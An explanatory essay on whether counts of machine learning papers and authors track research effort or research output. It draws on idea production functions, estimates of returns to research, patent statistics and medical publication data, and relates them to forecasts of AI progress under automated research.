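# Do machine learning paper counts measure research effort, research output or neither?

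## What a model of AI progress needs from a paper count

A paper count is the number of research papers a field publishes in a given period, usually a year. Economists and artificial intelligence (AI) forecasters use paper counts to estimate how fast research is growing. The method works well for machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs learn from data, because the field publishes many papers and open catalogues record the date, authors and topic of each one.

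A rising paper count may mean that people are doing more research, since papers take work to write. It may also mean that people are learning more, since papers report something new, at least in principle. Models of AI progress treat these as separate quantities. Research input, or effort, is the labour put into research, ideally adjusted for skill, together with the computing used for experiments. Research output is the new ideas or improvements in technology that result. Nobody has a direct measurement of either for machine learning as a whole, so modellers have used paper counts as a proxy for both.

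### The idea production function

The equation that keeps input and output apart is the idea production function. It relates research input and the existing level of technology to the rate of progress. The economist Charles Jones introduced the usual form in 1995 to describe the productivity of whole economies, and Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, survey the ways of fitting it to data:

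growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

A is the level of the technology. For AI, this is usually software efficiency, which measures how little computing a system needs to reach a fixed level of performance, compared with a base year. If one year's models need a third as much computing as the previous year's for the same performance, A has tripled. I is research input, and θ (theta) is a constant that sets the scale.

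The exponent λ (lambda) describes how the rate of progress changes when more people work at the same time. If λ is below 1, doubling the effort less than doubles the rate of progress, for instance because researchers duplicate one another's work. A second exponent, β (beta), describes how the effort needed for further gains changes as the technology improves. If β is above zero, each further percentage gain takes more effort than the last, because researchers have already made the easier discoveries. If β is zero, a fixed number of researchers could keep a technology improving at a constant percentage rate forever, which a good deal of growth theory once assumed.

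Suppose now that A and I both grow at steady percentage rates. The left side of the equation is then constant, so the right side must be constant too, and the growing push from I^λ has to cancel the growing drag from A^(−β). The push grows at λ times the growth rate of I, and the drag at β times the growth rate of A. Setting them equal gives

r = λ/β = (growth rate of A) / (growth rate of I)

The ratio r is the returns to research effort. If a field's input grows by 20% a year and its software efficiency by 30%, both compounding continuously, then r is 1.5, and each doubling of input goes with a rise in efficiency by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8. Exponents of λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4 would produce this pattern, since 0.6 × 20 and 0.4 × 30 both equal 12, but so would λ = 1.2 and β = 0.8. Under steady growth, we can therefore estimate r from the data, but not λ or β separately.

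The formula can fail badly when growth is not steady. Erdil and colleagues tried it on Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Their input was the number of test games its developers run each day. This number grew by 23% a year and efficiency by 55%, which gives an r of about 2.4. A statistical fit to the whole history gave an r of 0.825.

Still, the formula shows that a paper count used as an input only has to match the growth rate of research effort. It makes no difference whether a paper takes two years of one person's work or ten, because θ absorbs any constant factor. A change over time in the effort behind a typical paper would bias the estimate. If that effort halves over a decade, the count overstates the growth of input and the estimate of r is too low. Similarly, when papers are used as an output, the amount of new knowledge in each one has to stay constant.

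### Why r = 1 matters

The value of r matters most if AI systems do all AI research, which is a less remote prospect than it was. According to figures from the AI company Anthropic, cited in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code by May 2026.

In their model, full automation ties input to output. Better software means more or better automated researchers, so I becomes proportional to A. Putting A in place of I in the equation leaves

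growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ−β)

If λ exceeds β, so that r is above 1, each improvement raises the growth rate. If r is below 1, each improvement lowers it, and if r equals 1, the growth rate stays constant. With the exponents 0.6 and 0.4 from the example above, each doubling of efficiency makes growth about 15% faster. If β is 0.8 instead, each doubling makes growth about 13% slower.

Chan and colleagues take λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, averages over three areas of AI research, and start from software efficiency that doubles every four and a half months. Each doubling then takes about 76% as long as the one before, and progress is ten times faster after roughly a year and a half. Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated the exponents from publication data in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, published by the research organisation Epoch AI. Their central values of r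 lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but two of the three 90% intervals extend below 1. Whether a model forecasts runaway progress or a fizzle can therefore depend on the estimated growth rate of a publication count, and on whether that count belongs in the equation as input at all.

Even a well-measured r above 1 would not settle the question, because the simple model ignores other bottlenecks. Researchers need computing to run experiments, data to train on, and time for long training runs to finish, and some tasks may be hard to automate. Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing accounts for about two-thirds of the response of research input to growth in labour and computing together. If automation multiplied the number of researchers while the supply of computing stayed fixed, only labour's third would count. Under one standard assumption about how the two combine, r would then have to be divided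 by three before being compared with 1, and all their estimates would fall below 1. It is unclear how easily labour can replace computing. Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from two versions of their model in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). METR, a group that assesses risks from advanced AI, lists similar bottlenecks in its note *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026) and finds none of the evidence for them overwhelming.

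### Effective researchers

Outside AI, the standard measure of research input is based on spending. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) asked in *Are ideas getting harder to find?* whether the same research effort keeps producing the same percentage growth. They measured effort as the number of "effective researchers", which is total spending on research and development divided by the wage of a highly skilled worker.

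Clancy's OECD review, also titled *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, gives a worked example. An industry spends $20 million on research in 1950, when a scientist earns $20,000, and $80 million in 2000, when a scientist earns $80,000. The effective number of researchers is the number of scientists the whole budget could hire, which is 1,000 in both years. If half the money goes on equipment and materials, the industry employs only 500.

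In the working paper that preceded the article, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) give two advantages of dividing by the wage. It counts equipment as well as labour, and it roughly adjusts for skill, since a less able researcher will usually earn less and so add less to the budget. The skill adjustment depends on wages following ability, and the paper's wage series, the earnings of male college graduates, also shifts as more people go to college.

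Bloom and colleagues find that research effort generally rises while productivity per researcher falls. They define research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of effective researchers working on it. For the United States economy as a whole, they find that effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s and research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. Computer chips are the best-known case. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, a regularity known as Moore's Law, and keeping that pace now takes more than 18 times as many effective researchers as it did then. For diseases, Bloom and colleagues resorted to counts of articles and clinical trials to measure effort.

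Some critics reject percentage growth as the measure of research output. Clancy gives the example of American corn. Between 1980 and 2008, research effort stayed roughly constant and yields rose by a steady 1.5 bushels per acre each year. Percentage growth slowed from 1.5% to 1%, so ideas became harder to find by the standard of Bloom and colleagues, but research productivity did not fall if output is measured in bushels. The idea production function uses percentage growth, so anyone who applies it to AI is measuring progress that way too.

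Erdil and colleagues raise a more serious objection. They refitted the American data and could not rule out that λ is zero, which would mean that the measured input has no effect on productivity growth. Both series rise so smoothly together that 67 years of data provide about as much information for separating the two exponents as three independent observations would. The descriptive finding still holds, since effort grew and growth rates did not. But even decades of official statistics may not be enough to show that a plausible input series is the right one.

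Measuring effort by spending also requires deciding whose research to include. In their baseline for Moore's Law, Bloom and colleagues estimate that research productivity fell by a factor of 18. Other ways of dividing up the industry's budgets by firm give factors between 8 and 26, and counting Intel alone gives 347, because Intel was a tiny part of the industry in 1971.

### Why AI researchers count publications instead

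Machine learning has no record of research spending like the budgets semiconductor firms have reported for half a century. Much of the research was done in universities, where nobody kept separate accounts for it, and much of the rest in companies that publish little about how they divide their research money. Whitfill and Wu had to assemble their own data on labour and computing, which cover only four companies from 2014 to 2024. Ho and Whitfill tried using OpenAI's staff numbers and computing budget from 2022 to 2025 instead of paper counts. They point out that this leaves out the academic research OpenAI draws on, and that nobody knows how much computing academics used over the years.

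Official statistics do not supply the missing data. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, started with all American investment in computing and assumed that AI research took a constant share of it. Their own check casts doubt on that assumption, because the revenue of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, was equivalent to 1% of American investment in computer equipment in 2001 and 18% in 2022.

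Companies could supply some of the missing information. Chan and colleagues want them to report how they split research spending between people, computing for experiments, and computing for AI systems that do research, and METR also calls on them to release more information. Such reports would help with the next few years, but estimates of r also need data from past decades, and the reports would add little about university research in the 1990s.

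OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, tags papers by topic, so an analyst can choose a combination such as "computer vision" and "deep learning" and get a yearly series of paper counts in an afternoon. The analyst still has to decide what to count.

### Papers, authors and fractions

A hypothetical field produces three papers in a year. Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev write one together, Ana and Ben write another, and Ana writes the third alone.

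| Kind of count | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | Each paper counts once | 3 |
| Unique authors | Each person who signed at least one paper counts once | 4 |
| Fractional papers | Each paper is split equally among its authors | Ana 1.75, Ben 0.75, Chloe 0.25, Dev 0.25 |

Full counting, the alternative to fractional counting, credits each author with a whole paper. Ana gets three, Ben two, and Chloe and Dev one each, for a total of seven. The fractions add up to three, the same as the plain paper count, so fractional counting doesn't change the total for a whole field. It matters when an analyst divides the credit among people, companies or countries. If Ana is the only one of the four who works at a certain laboratory, that laboratory has three papers by full counting and 1.75 by fractional counting.

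The number of papers grows faster than the number of unique authors whenever the average number of papers per author grows faster than the average number of authors per paper. This is because the number of papers times the average number of authors per paper equals the number of unique authors times the average number of papers per author. Both products count every author name on every paper. When the two counts grow at different rates, at most one can have the growth rate that the formula for r requires.

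The literature does not always distinguish paper counts from counts of unique authors. Erdil and colleagues used unique authors as their input for several kinds of software. Ho and Whitfill say their input is the number of papers and that this follows previous work, while Chan and colleagues say the same estimates are based on unique authors.

Behind the choice of count lies the disagreement about its meaning, on which there are three positions:

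- Papers measure effort, because writing one takes a fairly stable amount of skilled work, so the count belongs in the equation as I.
- Papers measure output, because each one adds to knowledge, and people and computing are the inputs that produced it; this is how Douglas and Verstyuk use them.
- Papers measure neither, because the work and the knowledge in a typical paper both change over time, and some of the research that most improves AI never reaches a journal or conference.

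## The case for papers as a measure of effort

To produce a paper, researchers have to read earlier papers, write code, run experiments and describe what they found, and reviewers often reject papers that look like too little work. If each paper is the report of a finished project, a count of papers shows how many projects a field finished in a year, and so roughly how much work its researchers did, whether or not the projects led anywhere.

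Paper counts can measure effort even if papers differ in how much new knowledge they contain. As a technology improves and the remaining discoveries get harder, the typical project may bring a smaller gain but still take about as much work as before. If researchers then have to finish twice as many projects a year to maintain the same rate of progress, a doubled paper count correctly shows that effort has doubled.

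Papers may measure effort better than a headcount does. Ho and Whitfill argue that a paper count is a proxy for the number of researchers, adjusted for productivity, since more productive researchers publish more. Suppose a field has 100 researchers who each write one paper a year, and 50 experienced people join who each write three. The headcount rises by 50% and the paper count by 150%. If the newcomers do three times as much research as the others, effort also rises by 150%. A headcount also gives too much weight to people who work mainly in other fields. A statistician who helps with one computer vision paper in a year counts as one author, the same as a full-time vision researcher who co-writes six.

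Erdil and colleagues point out that the usual alternative, research spending divided by wages, may also fail to correct for skill when a field expands, because the latest recruit may be less productive than the average researcher. If less productive recruits also publish less, a paper count corrects for this automatically.

However, the skill argument works only for differences between researchers. Suppose the original 100 researchers start writing two papers each because universities now reward longer publication lists. The paper count doubles although nobody does more research, so the headcount is the accurate measure of effort in this case. Anyone who uses papers as an input has to assume that such changes in publishing habits are small, or measure them.

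### Publications and clinical trials in medicine

Bloom and colleagues used publications as an input when they studied whether medical research still saves as many years of life per unit of effort as it once did. They could not easily find research spending broken down by disease. Clancy notes in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* that counting the researchers or dollars devoted to one disease is especially difficult when knowledge spills over from work on other diseases.

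Bloom and colleagues searched PubMed, a database of medical literature, using the US National Library of Medicine's subject headings. Their broad measure of effort was every publication under a heading such as "Neoplasms", the medical term for tumours. Their narrow measure was the subset that reported clinical trials. They knew that other studies had treated publications as an output, and said explicitly that they were treating them as a measure of effort instead.

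They measured output as years of life saved per 1,000 people. This is the product of the share of deaths that the disease causes, the average number of years lost by a person who dies of it, and the percentage fall in its death rate. For example, if a disease causes 20% of deaths, people who die of it lose ten years on average, and its death rate falls by 2%, the gain is 0.2 × 10 × 0.02 = 0.04 years per person, or 40 years per 1,000 people. They used years instead of percentage growth because American life expectancy has risen in a straight line since 1950, by about 1.8 years per decade.

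Research productivity is then years of life saved divided by either the number of publications or the number of trials. The table shows the factors by which each measure of effort grew and research productivity fell.

| Disease and period | Rise in publications | Fall in productivity per publication | Rise in trials | Fall in productivity per trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cancers, 1975–2006 | 3.5 | 1.2 | 14.1 | 4.8 |
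| Breast cancer, 1975–2006 | 5.9 | 8.2 | 16.3 | 22.6 |
| Heart disease, 1968–2011 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 24.2 | 25.3 |

For cancer as a whole, the years of life saved peaked at over 100 per 1,000 people around 1990 and dropped to about 60 in the 2000s, while publications kept rising. Publications were evidently a poor guide to progress against cancer, which counts against using them as the output in this equation. This decline doesn't prove that publications measure effort, since they could also measure knowledge that had yet to help patients.

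The results depend heavily on which publications count as effort. Research on all cancers was nearly as productive in 2006 as in 1975 when measured per publication, but about a fifth as productive when measured per trial. The results differ because trials multiplied four times as much as publications did, and the data don't show which of the two was closer to the real growth of effort.

Bloom and colleagues did have spending figures for one area of medicine, the pharmaceutical industry, and we can check the publication-based measures against them. Between 1970 and 2014, the industry's effective number of researchers grew by 6.0% a year. Publications on the three diseases grew by 3.6% to 5.7% a year, and trials by 7.1% to 9.0%. The comparison is loose, because drug companies work on many other diseases and much medical research happens elsewhere. But the spending-based figure falls between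 the two publication-based measures, which suggests that neither is far off.

Bloom and colleagues also cite a study by the economist Frank Lichtenberg, who used publications in a similar way and found a link between the number of publications on particular cancers and later mortality from them. The link is equally consistent with publications tracking effort or discoveries, so it doesn't show which they track.

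### Authors in machine learning

Tamay Besiroglu, later a co-author of Erdil's, applied the approach to machine learning in a 2020 master's thesis. Besiroglu measured effort by counting the unique authors who published on a topic, using data from the citation database Web of Science and the preprint server arXiv. Besiroglu compared these counts with progress on 93 benchmarks, which are standard tests such as classifying a fixed set of images.

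Clancy summarises the results for computer vision, which has 56 measures of progress. The number of authors grew about tenfold, but performance did not improve any faster, so improvement per researcher fell. Besiroglu found the same pattern in natural language processing, which deals with text and speech, and in machine learning on graphs, which are networks of connected items.

One could object that researchers came to care about things other than benchmark scores. Clancy considers this objection for crops and computer chips and finds that the shift in aims would have to be implausibly large. Likewise, if effort in computer vision rose tenfold and research stayed as productive as ever, the share of research aimed at the benchmarks must have fallen by 90%. That seems a little less implausible than for corn, because vision researchers found many new applications in a short time, but it would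 still be a very large change.

Erdil and colleagues kept unique authors as the input and replaced benchmark scores with software efficiency. They took the authors from OpenAlex and studied four fields:

- computer vision;
- reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error;
- SAT solvers, which are programs that find out whether a logical formula can be true;
- linear programming, a method for finding the best solution to a problem with linear constraints.

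For reinforcement learning, efficiency means needing less experience to learn a task, not less computing.

The next table gives their results. Its third column, the doubling time of the input, is calculated from their figures by multiplying the doubling time of efficiency by the simple ratio of growth rates, which they also report.

| Field and period | Efficiency doubles every | Unique authors double every | Median r | 90% interval |
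|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 9 months | 13 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | 11 months | 18 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | 2 years | 8 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 9.5 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

Some of the output figures are rough. For SAT solvers, Erdil and colleagues estimated a doubling time for software by combining the two-year doubling of Moore's Law with a finding that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware.

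### How one growth rate can yield an estimate

For each of these fields, Erdil and colleagues had only one number for output, its average growth rate over several years. That number can't determine all three unknown constants in the idea production function (θ, λ and β), so they used Bayesian inference, which starts with a range of plausible values and gives more weight to those that agree with the data.

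The starting assumptions, set before looking at any data, gave λ and β each a median of 1 and a 90% interval from about 0.08 to 12.7. The corresponding interval for r ran from 0.03 to 37.5, which allowed for almost any degree of diminishing returns.

Each combination of values, together with the yearly number of authors, predicts how much efficiency should have grown over the period, with some random variation. Combinations that predict growth close to what was observed gain weight, and the rest lose weight. For computer vision, this single comparison narrows the interval for r to between 0.82 and 2.42. The separate exponents remain uncertain, with λ anywhere from 0.29 to 6.02.

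The median values of λ are above 1 in all four fields. Taken literally, these values mean that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the rate of progress. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic and attribute them to a lack of data. They hope that the ratio r is more reliable than its parts.

The estimates are less certain than the width of their intervals suggests, for two reasons. First, the method needs a starting assumption about how fast efficiency would normally grow. Erdil and colleagues chose one under which input and output typically grow exponentially together, and they warn that this choice has a considerable effect. Second, the method assumes that the number of unique authors is the right measure of input, which can't be tested with a single growth rate.

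### Where a field begins and ends

The computer vision estimate depends heavily on which papers are counted. It covers only papers with both the "computer vision" and "deep learning" (neural networks with many layers) labels in OpenAlex. By this estimate, the number of authors doubled every 13 months, growing nearly 600-fold between 2012 and 2022. Besiroglu's count for computer vision rose only about tenfold, although it may not cover the same years.

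Deep learning was a small part of computer vision in 2012, and many vision researchers took it up over the next decade. In a count limited to deep learning, each of them appears as a new researcher. More generally, Erdil and colleagues explain that narrow measures of input in a young field often grow far faster than broad ones because they start from a lower base.

If the number of authors had grown tenfold over the decade instead, the simple ratio of growth rates would be 4.0, not 1.45. The narrow count is appropriate if almost all the efficiency gains in neural networks came from people already working on deep learning. If the wider field supplied many of the ideas, the narrow count exaggerates the growth of effort and makes r too low.

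Spending data have the same weakness. Bloom and colleagues found that research on corn yields grew 23-fold between 1969 and 2009 if they counted only work on better seeds, and 5.3-fold if they added crop protection. With paper counts, an analyst can at least change what is included and repeat the calculation, which company accounts rarely allow.

Some models need the size of the research workforce as well as its growth rate. GATE, a model of AI automation that Epoch AI released in 2025, starts from about 20,000 unique authors in 2019. If the count is off by the same factor every year, the error doesn't affect the growth rate, but it does affect a comparison between the number of human researchers and the number of AI systems that could join them.

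### Ho and Whitfill's estimates

Ho and Whitfill repeated the exercise for computer vision and reinforcement learning and added language models, the systems behind chatbots. They selected papers by OpenAlex concept. A paper on computer vision or language models had to carry two concepts, and a paper on reinforcement learning only one:

| OpenAlex concept | Code | Field it helps to select |
|---|---|---|
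| Deep learning | C108583219 | Computer vision and language models |
| Computer vision | C31972630 | Computer vision |
| Natural language processing | C204321447 | Language models |
| Reinforcement learning | C97541855 | Reinforcement learning |

Ho and Whitfill used the same codes for computer vision and reinforcement learning as Erdil and colleagues, and the same Bayesian method. They measured output using existing estimates of software progress. For language models, these estimates imply that training a system takes about a third as much computing as training an equally good one did a year earlier. They had only an average rate for each field, so they assumed that progress was steady, and they say the evidence for this is quite weak. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, may have sped progress up.

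Their central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9, and the highest is for language models. Chan and colleagues list the three 90% intervals without saying which field each belongs to: 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21. The last must be for language models, because Ho and Whitfill say that the language model interval lies above 1. The first is probably for computer vision and the second for reinforcement learning.

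The language model interval supports only weak conclusions. Its lower end is barely above 1, and it overlaps heavily with the others. It also depends on a count that leaves out research language models clearly use. Ho and Whitfill give the example of residual connections, which let information skip a layer of a neural network. The Transformer, the design behind most language models, uses them, but the inspiration came largely from computer vision, so a count of language papers misses that work. Including every vision paper would add a great deal of research unrelated to language.

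As Chan and colleagues note, leaving out a neighbouring field distorts r unless effort there grows at the same rate as in the field being studied. If effort there grew more slowly, the count overstates the growth of effort and r comes out too low; if it grew faster, r comes out too high. For language models, the direction of the error is unclear without deciding which vision papers to include.

### Did they count papers or authors?

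Ho and Whitfill describe their input as papers, while Chan and colleagues describe Ho and Whitfill's input as unique authors. The argument that productive researchers publish more supports the first description, because it makes sense only for papers. But the second also has support, since the earlier work whose method Ho and Whitfill follow counted authors, and Chan and colleagues thank Ho for feedback on their article.

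The results offer a clue. If Ho and Whitfill had counted authors, with the same codes, the same method and similar figures for efficiency, they should have come close to the earlier estimates. Both of their intervals for the shared fields are lower instead. The one for computer vision runs from 0.73 to 2.09, compared with 0.82 to 2.42 in the earlier work, and the one for reinforcement learning from 0.38 to 2.71, compared with 0.46 to 3.67. (This assumes that the intervals belong to the fields in the order given above, but swapping them would only make the mismatch larger.)

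A faster-growing input gives a lower r, so counting papers would explain the difference if the number of papers grew faster than the number of authors. A newer version of the OpenAlex data or a different choice of years could also explain it. It seems more likely that they counted papers, but the question remains open.

The kind of effort the count represents is also ambiguous. In their main text, Ho and Whitfill treat papers as a proxy for the number of researchers. In the appendix, they use papers to represent the whole research input, which combines labour with the computing used for experiments. Chan and colleagues treat the result as a measure of labour alone.

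Whether papers represent labour alone or labour and computing together affects the comparison with r = 1. If they represent both, r needs the downward correction for a fixed supply of computing before anyone uses it to forecast what automated researchers could do. If they represent labour alone, the input omits the growth of computing, and some of the progress that came from larger experiments will be attributed to researchers. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this would raise the estimate of r. They mention that the Transformer improves efficiency much more when developers train big models, so part of the measured progress in software appeared only because computing grew. On either interpretation, the central estimates are probably too high as a guide to what extra labour could achieve by itself.

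### Constant effort per paper

All these uses of publication data assume that the effort behind each counted unit stays constant or changes at a known rate. For a count of unique authors, that effort is the time and skill the average author gives to the field in a year. For Bloom and colleagues, it is the effort behind each medical publication or clinical trial.

A known change in effort per paper is easy to correct for, because the growth rate of total effort is the growth rate of the paper count plus the growth rate of effort per paper. If the count grows by 40% a year and effort per paper shrinks by 5% a year, both compounding continuously, total effort grows by 35% a year.

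An unknown change in effort per author distorts the ratio of efficiency doublings to author doublings less in a field that is growing fast. By Erdil and colleagues' figures, efficiency in computer vision doubled about 13.3 times between 2012 and 2022 and the number of authors about 9.2 times, a ratio of 1.45. If effort per author had halved over the decade, for example because more authors were students or occasional contributors, total effort would have doubled 8.2 times. The ratio would then rise to 1.63, a modest change compared with the width of the 90% interval.

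The same drift would ruin the estimate for linear programming, where the number of authors doubled only about twice in twenty years. If effort per author halved every decade, total effort hardly grew, and the ratio would jump from 1.5 to about 30. Machine learning's rapid growth therefore makes it one of the better fields for using publications as a measure of input, provided that effort per author falls no faster than this.

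Automation could break the link between papers and labour. Chan and colleagues describe an automated system that came up with research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine learning conference, where standards can be somewhat lower than for the main programme. Such a paper takes computing and very little human work. Historical estimates of r avoid this problem because their data predate such systems, but a paper count for the late 2020s will mix human and automated effort in proportions that nobody has recorded.

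## The case for papers as a measure of output

When an automated system writes a paper, the paper count becomes a worse measure of human effort, but not necessarily of output. A paper that reports something new adds to what the field knows, whether a person or a machine did the work.

Journals and conferences expect every paper to claim something new. A team that spends a year on a method that doesn't work may have nothing to publish, while a student who has a good idea in a week may get a paper out of it. Two groups that work equally hard can therefore end the year with very different paper counts. That difference would be an error in a measure of effort, but in a measure of output it shows which group had more success.

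Employment statistics, payrolls and author lists show how many people do research, but no comparable records exist for the ideas they produce. An analyst who treats papers as an input gives up one of the few available measures of research output, and can no longer use them to estimate how much each researcher produces.

### The older dispute about patents

Economists have argued over the same question about patents since at least the 1950s. Before a patent is granted, an examiner has to agree that the invention is new and potentially useful. Griliches surveyed this research in *Patent Statistics as Economic Indicators* (1990), and thought the standard of novelty was not very high, probably much like that of scientific journals. The US Patent Office eventually granted about two-thirds of the applications it received in the 1970s.

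Jacob Schmookler, an early figure in the field, first treated patents as a measure of output. He hoped they would explain the growth of total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra labour and capital don't account for. He found little correlation between the two, so he reinterpreted the same data as a measure of inventive activity, which one could in principle express in hours of work. The data were still useful because the United States had no general statistics on research and development (R&D) spending before the late 1950s.

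Griliches sets out the problem in three equations:

K = R + u

P = aK + v

Z = bK + e

R is research spending, K is new knowledge, P is the number of patents, and Z is something that knowledge affects, such as a firm's productivity. The letters a and b are constants. The term u stands for luck and other influences on discovery, v for the error in patents as a measure of knowledge, and e for everything else that affects Z. Substituting the first equation into the second gives P = aR + au + v.

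Research spending produces knowledge, so patents rise with spending even if they measure knowledge. A correlation between patents and spending is therefore little evidence of whether patents are an input or an output. Comparing firms that spend the same amount is more informative. If patents reflect the luck in research, the firms with more patents should later do better.

Across firms, differences in R&D spending account for about 90% of the variation in patents. Griliches took this as a sign that patents may be a good indicator of knowledge, since under his assumptions they must correlate even more closely with knowledge than with R&D spending. Within a single firm over time, R&D spending accounts for only about 30% of the variation. Models of AI progress depend on changes over time, so the lower figure is more relevant to them.

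Long-run trends in patents were also hard to interpret. American companies' real R&D spending grew by about 5% a year between the 1950s and the 1980s, while patent applications by US residents hardly grew. If patents measure output, research became much less productive. Griliches suspected instead that the average patent had come to represent more. Between 1965 and 1975, patents per scientist fell sharply in Britain, France and Germany, but by the estimates he cites, the value of patent rights per scientist held steady in Britain and Germany and fell only slightly in France.

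Some changes in patent counts were unrelated to research. Grants fell in the 1970s mainly because the Patent Office had fewer resources, and they dropped sharply in 1979 because it had no budget for printing approved patents. Erdil and colleagues warn that changes in patent law can distort the count whether it is used to measure input or output. Using such a series as an input would make research effort appear to have little effect on technology, and the estimate of λ would be too low.

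Griliches concluded that where detailed R&D data are missing, patents can stand in for "both inventive input and output", though he urged particular caution about changes over time. He mentions a study of CT scanners in which patents weighted by citations tracked the benefits to consumers, while plain counts tracked R&D spending. In *Appropriating the returns of patent statistics*, Mendonça, Confraria and Godinho (2021) traced nearly 2,000 articles that built on Griliches's survey. They still described the uses and limits of patent data as a core issue.

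### Papers as the product of universities and firms

Griliches himself later treated papers as output. In *Measuring Science*, Adams and Griliches (1996) compared the number of papers American universities published with their research inputs. When they used R&D spending as the input, the exponent was about 0.5, so a university that doubled its spending in a field would publish about 41% more papers. When they used the number of scientists and engineers instead, the exponent was 0.8, so doubling that number would bring 74% more papers. They took the difference as a sign that spending is a flawed measure of research input.

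The choice of journals mattered even more. Official figures for the whole country implied sharply diminishing returns to academic research, but that pattern disappeared when Adams and Griliches used newer data from an expanding set of journals. A catalogue that adds journals more slowly than scientists start new ones will make research look less productive than it is.

*Research Productivity in a System of Universities* covers eight fields of science in the 1980s. In six of them, papers grew at about the same rate as R&D, yet individual universities had diminishing returns in nearly every case. One explanation is spillovers, in which each university benefits from research done elsewhere.

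Spillovers are one of the better arguments for treating papers as a measure of output. If paper counts measured only a firm's own effort, other organisations' past research shouldn't affect how many papers it publishes. *The Origins of Industrial Scientific Discoveries* uses papers, "by analogy with patents", as the measure of output for 200 leading American R&D firms between 1981 and 1999. It finds that outside knowledge provides most of the returns to scale, and that universities contribute more of this knowledge than other firms do. The argument isn't conclusive, because firms in fields with strong university research may also hire people who are used to publishing.

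Evidence that funding leads to more papers is weaker support for treating papers as a measure of output. According to *The Effects of Research & Development Funding on Scientific Productivity*, an extra $1 million for a university chemistry department leads to about 19 more articles. But the money pays for more hours of work, so the number of articles would rise whether papers measure effort or output.

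### Douglas and Verstyuk's model

Douglas and Verstyuk apply the output reading to AI. Their model is

Y = A × K^0.2 × L^0.8

Y is the output of AI research. K is now the stock of computing power, not knowledge as in Griliches's equations, and L is the number of computer scientists and computer systems analysts working in the United States. A is a scale factor for research productivity, not the level of technology as in the idea production function. Doubling the number of researchers raises output by 74%, doubling computing power raises it by only 15%, and doubling both raises it by 100%.

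To calculate K, they divide each year's American investment in computers by the price of computing power, then add what remains of earlier purchases after depreciation. L comes from census data. They measure papers by the annual number of publications in Web of Science's "artificial intelligence" category, and patents by searching for the same phrase in an international database.

The exponents come from payroll figures, under the standard economic assumption that firms in competitive markets pay each input a share of income equal to its exponent. In 2017, employees in the American scientific research and development services industry received about 80% of its value added (sales minus purchased goods and services). The other 20% went to capital, compared with about 45% in the American economy as a whole. Douglas and Verstyuk treat computing as the only capital, which gives it an exponent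 of 0.2. They acknowledge that this may be too high, since other inputs such as energy also contribute.

Douglas and Verstyuk did not choose the exponents to fit the history of AI, so a good fit is some evidence for the model. They adjusted only the average level of A, which moves the predicted curve up or down without changing its slope.

They compared the predictions with six measures of output. One is their own Aggregate State of the Art Index, which combines results from 8,858 task-dataset pairs. It rises when researchers improve on earlier results, gives more weight to benchmarks with more reported results, and adds new benchmarks as they appear. The table shows R², the share of the variation in each measure that the model accounts for.

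| Measure of output | Observations | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | 25 | 0.93 |
| Papers | 26 | 0.88 |
| Chess program ratings | 22 | 0.79 |
| Aggregate State of the Art Index | 14 | 0.73 |
| Language modelling benchmark | 9 | 0.71 |
| Image classification benchmark | 12 | 0.66 |

The fit for papers is weaker support than it looks for treating them as a product of people and computing, because a series that mostly goes up can give a high R² even when the model's growth rate is wrong. If output grows at a steady rate, R² is still 0.89 when the model's growth rate is a third too high, and 0.75 when it is only half the true rate.

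The number of papers and patents doubles about every ten years. This is far slower than the 13-month doubling in the number of authors in deep learning for vision, because it covers a much broader field over about five decades. Douglas and Verstyuk suggest that the ten-year rate follows from growth in computing power, which doubles about every two years and so doubles five times in ten years. With an exponent of 0.2, five doublings of computing power produce one doubling of output.

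However, this calculation leaves out the growth of labour, which has the larger exponent. If the number of researchers grew by 3% a year, the model would predict that output doubles in about seven and a half years. The model's predictions do seem to grow faster than paper counts, which were mostly above the predictions in the early decades and usually below them in the last decade. The model also uses American inputs to predict worldwide papers, so it only works if America's share of the people and computing in AI research stays roughly constant.

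### Papers and benchmarks grow at different rates

The benchmark index doubles every two and a half to three years. In the ten years it takes the number of papers to double, the index rises between 10-fold and 16-fold. The model uses the same K and L for both, so it can't explain why the index grows so much faster.

Douglas and Verstyuk suggest that they may have underestimated the growth of computing for AI, since AI's share of all computing has probably risen. They cite Jaime Sevilla and colleagues, who found that the computing used to train landmark AI systems doubled every six months between 2010 and 2022. If all computing for AI research grew this fast, output would double every two and a half years even without more researchers, because 0.5 years divided by 0.2 is 2.5 years.

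That would match the benchmark index well. It would also match patents, which have grown about as fast as the index since 2012. But it would worsen the fit for papers, because they were already growing more slowly than the model predicted. So a better estimate of computing could strengthen the case that people and computing produce AI capability, but weaken the case that papers measure that output.

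A defender of paper counts could reply that the two measures have different units. A benchmark index has no natural scale, and this one compounds percentage improvements, so a doubling of the index need not mean a doubling of knowledge. The index might rise with the third or fourth power of the number of papers. If that power stayed the same over time, paper counts could still serve as a proxy for capability. But an analyst would have to estimate the power from the benchmarks, which would make the paper counts largely unnecessary.

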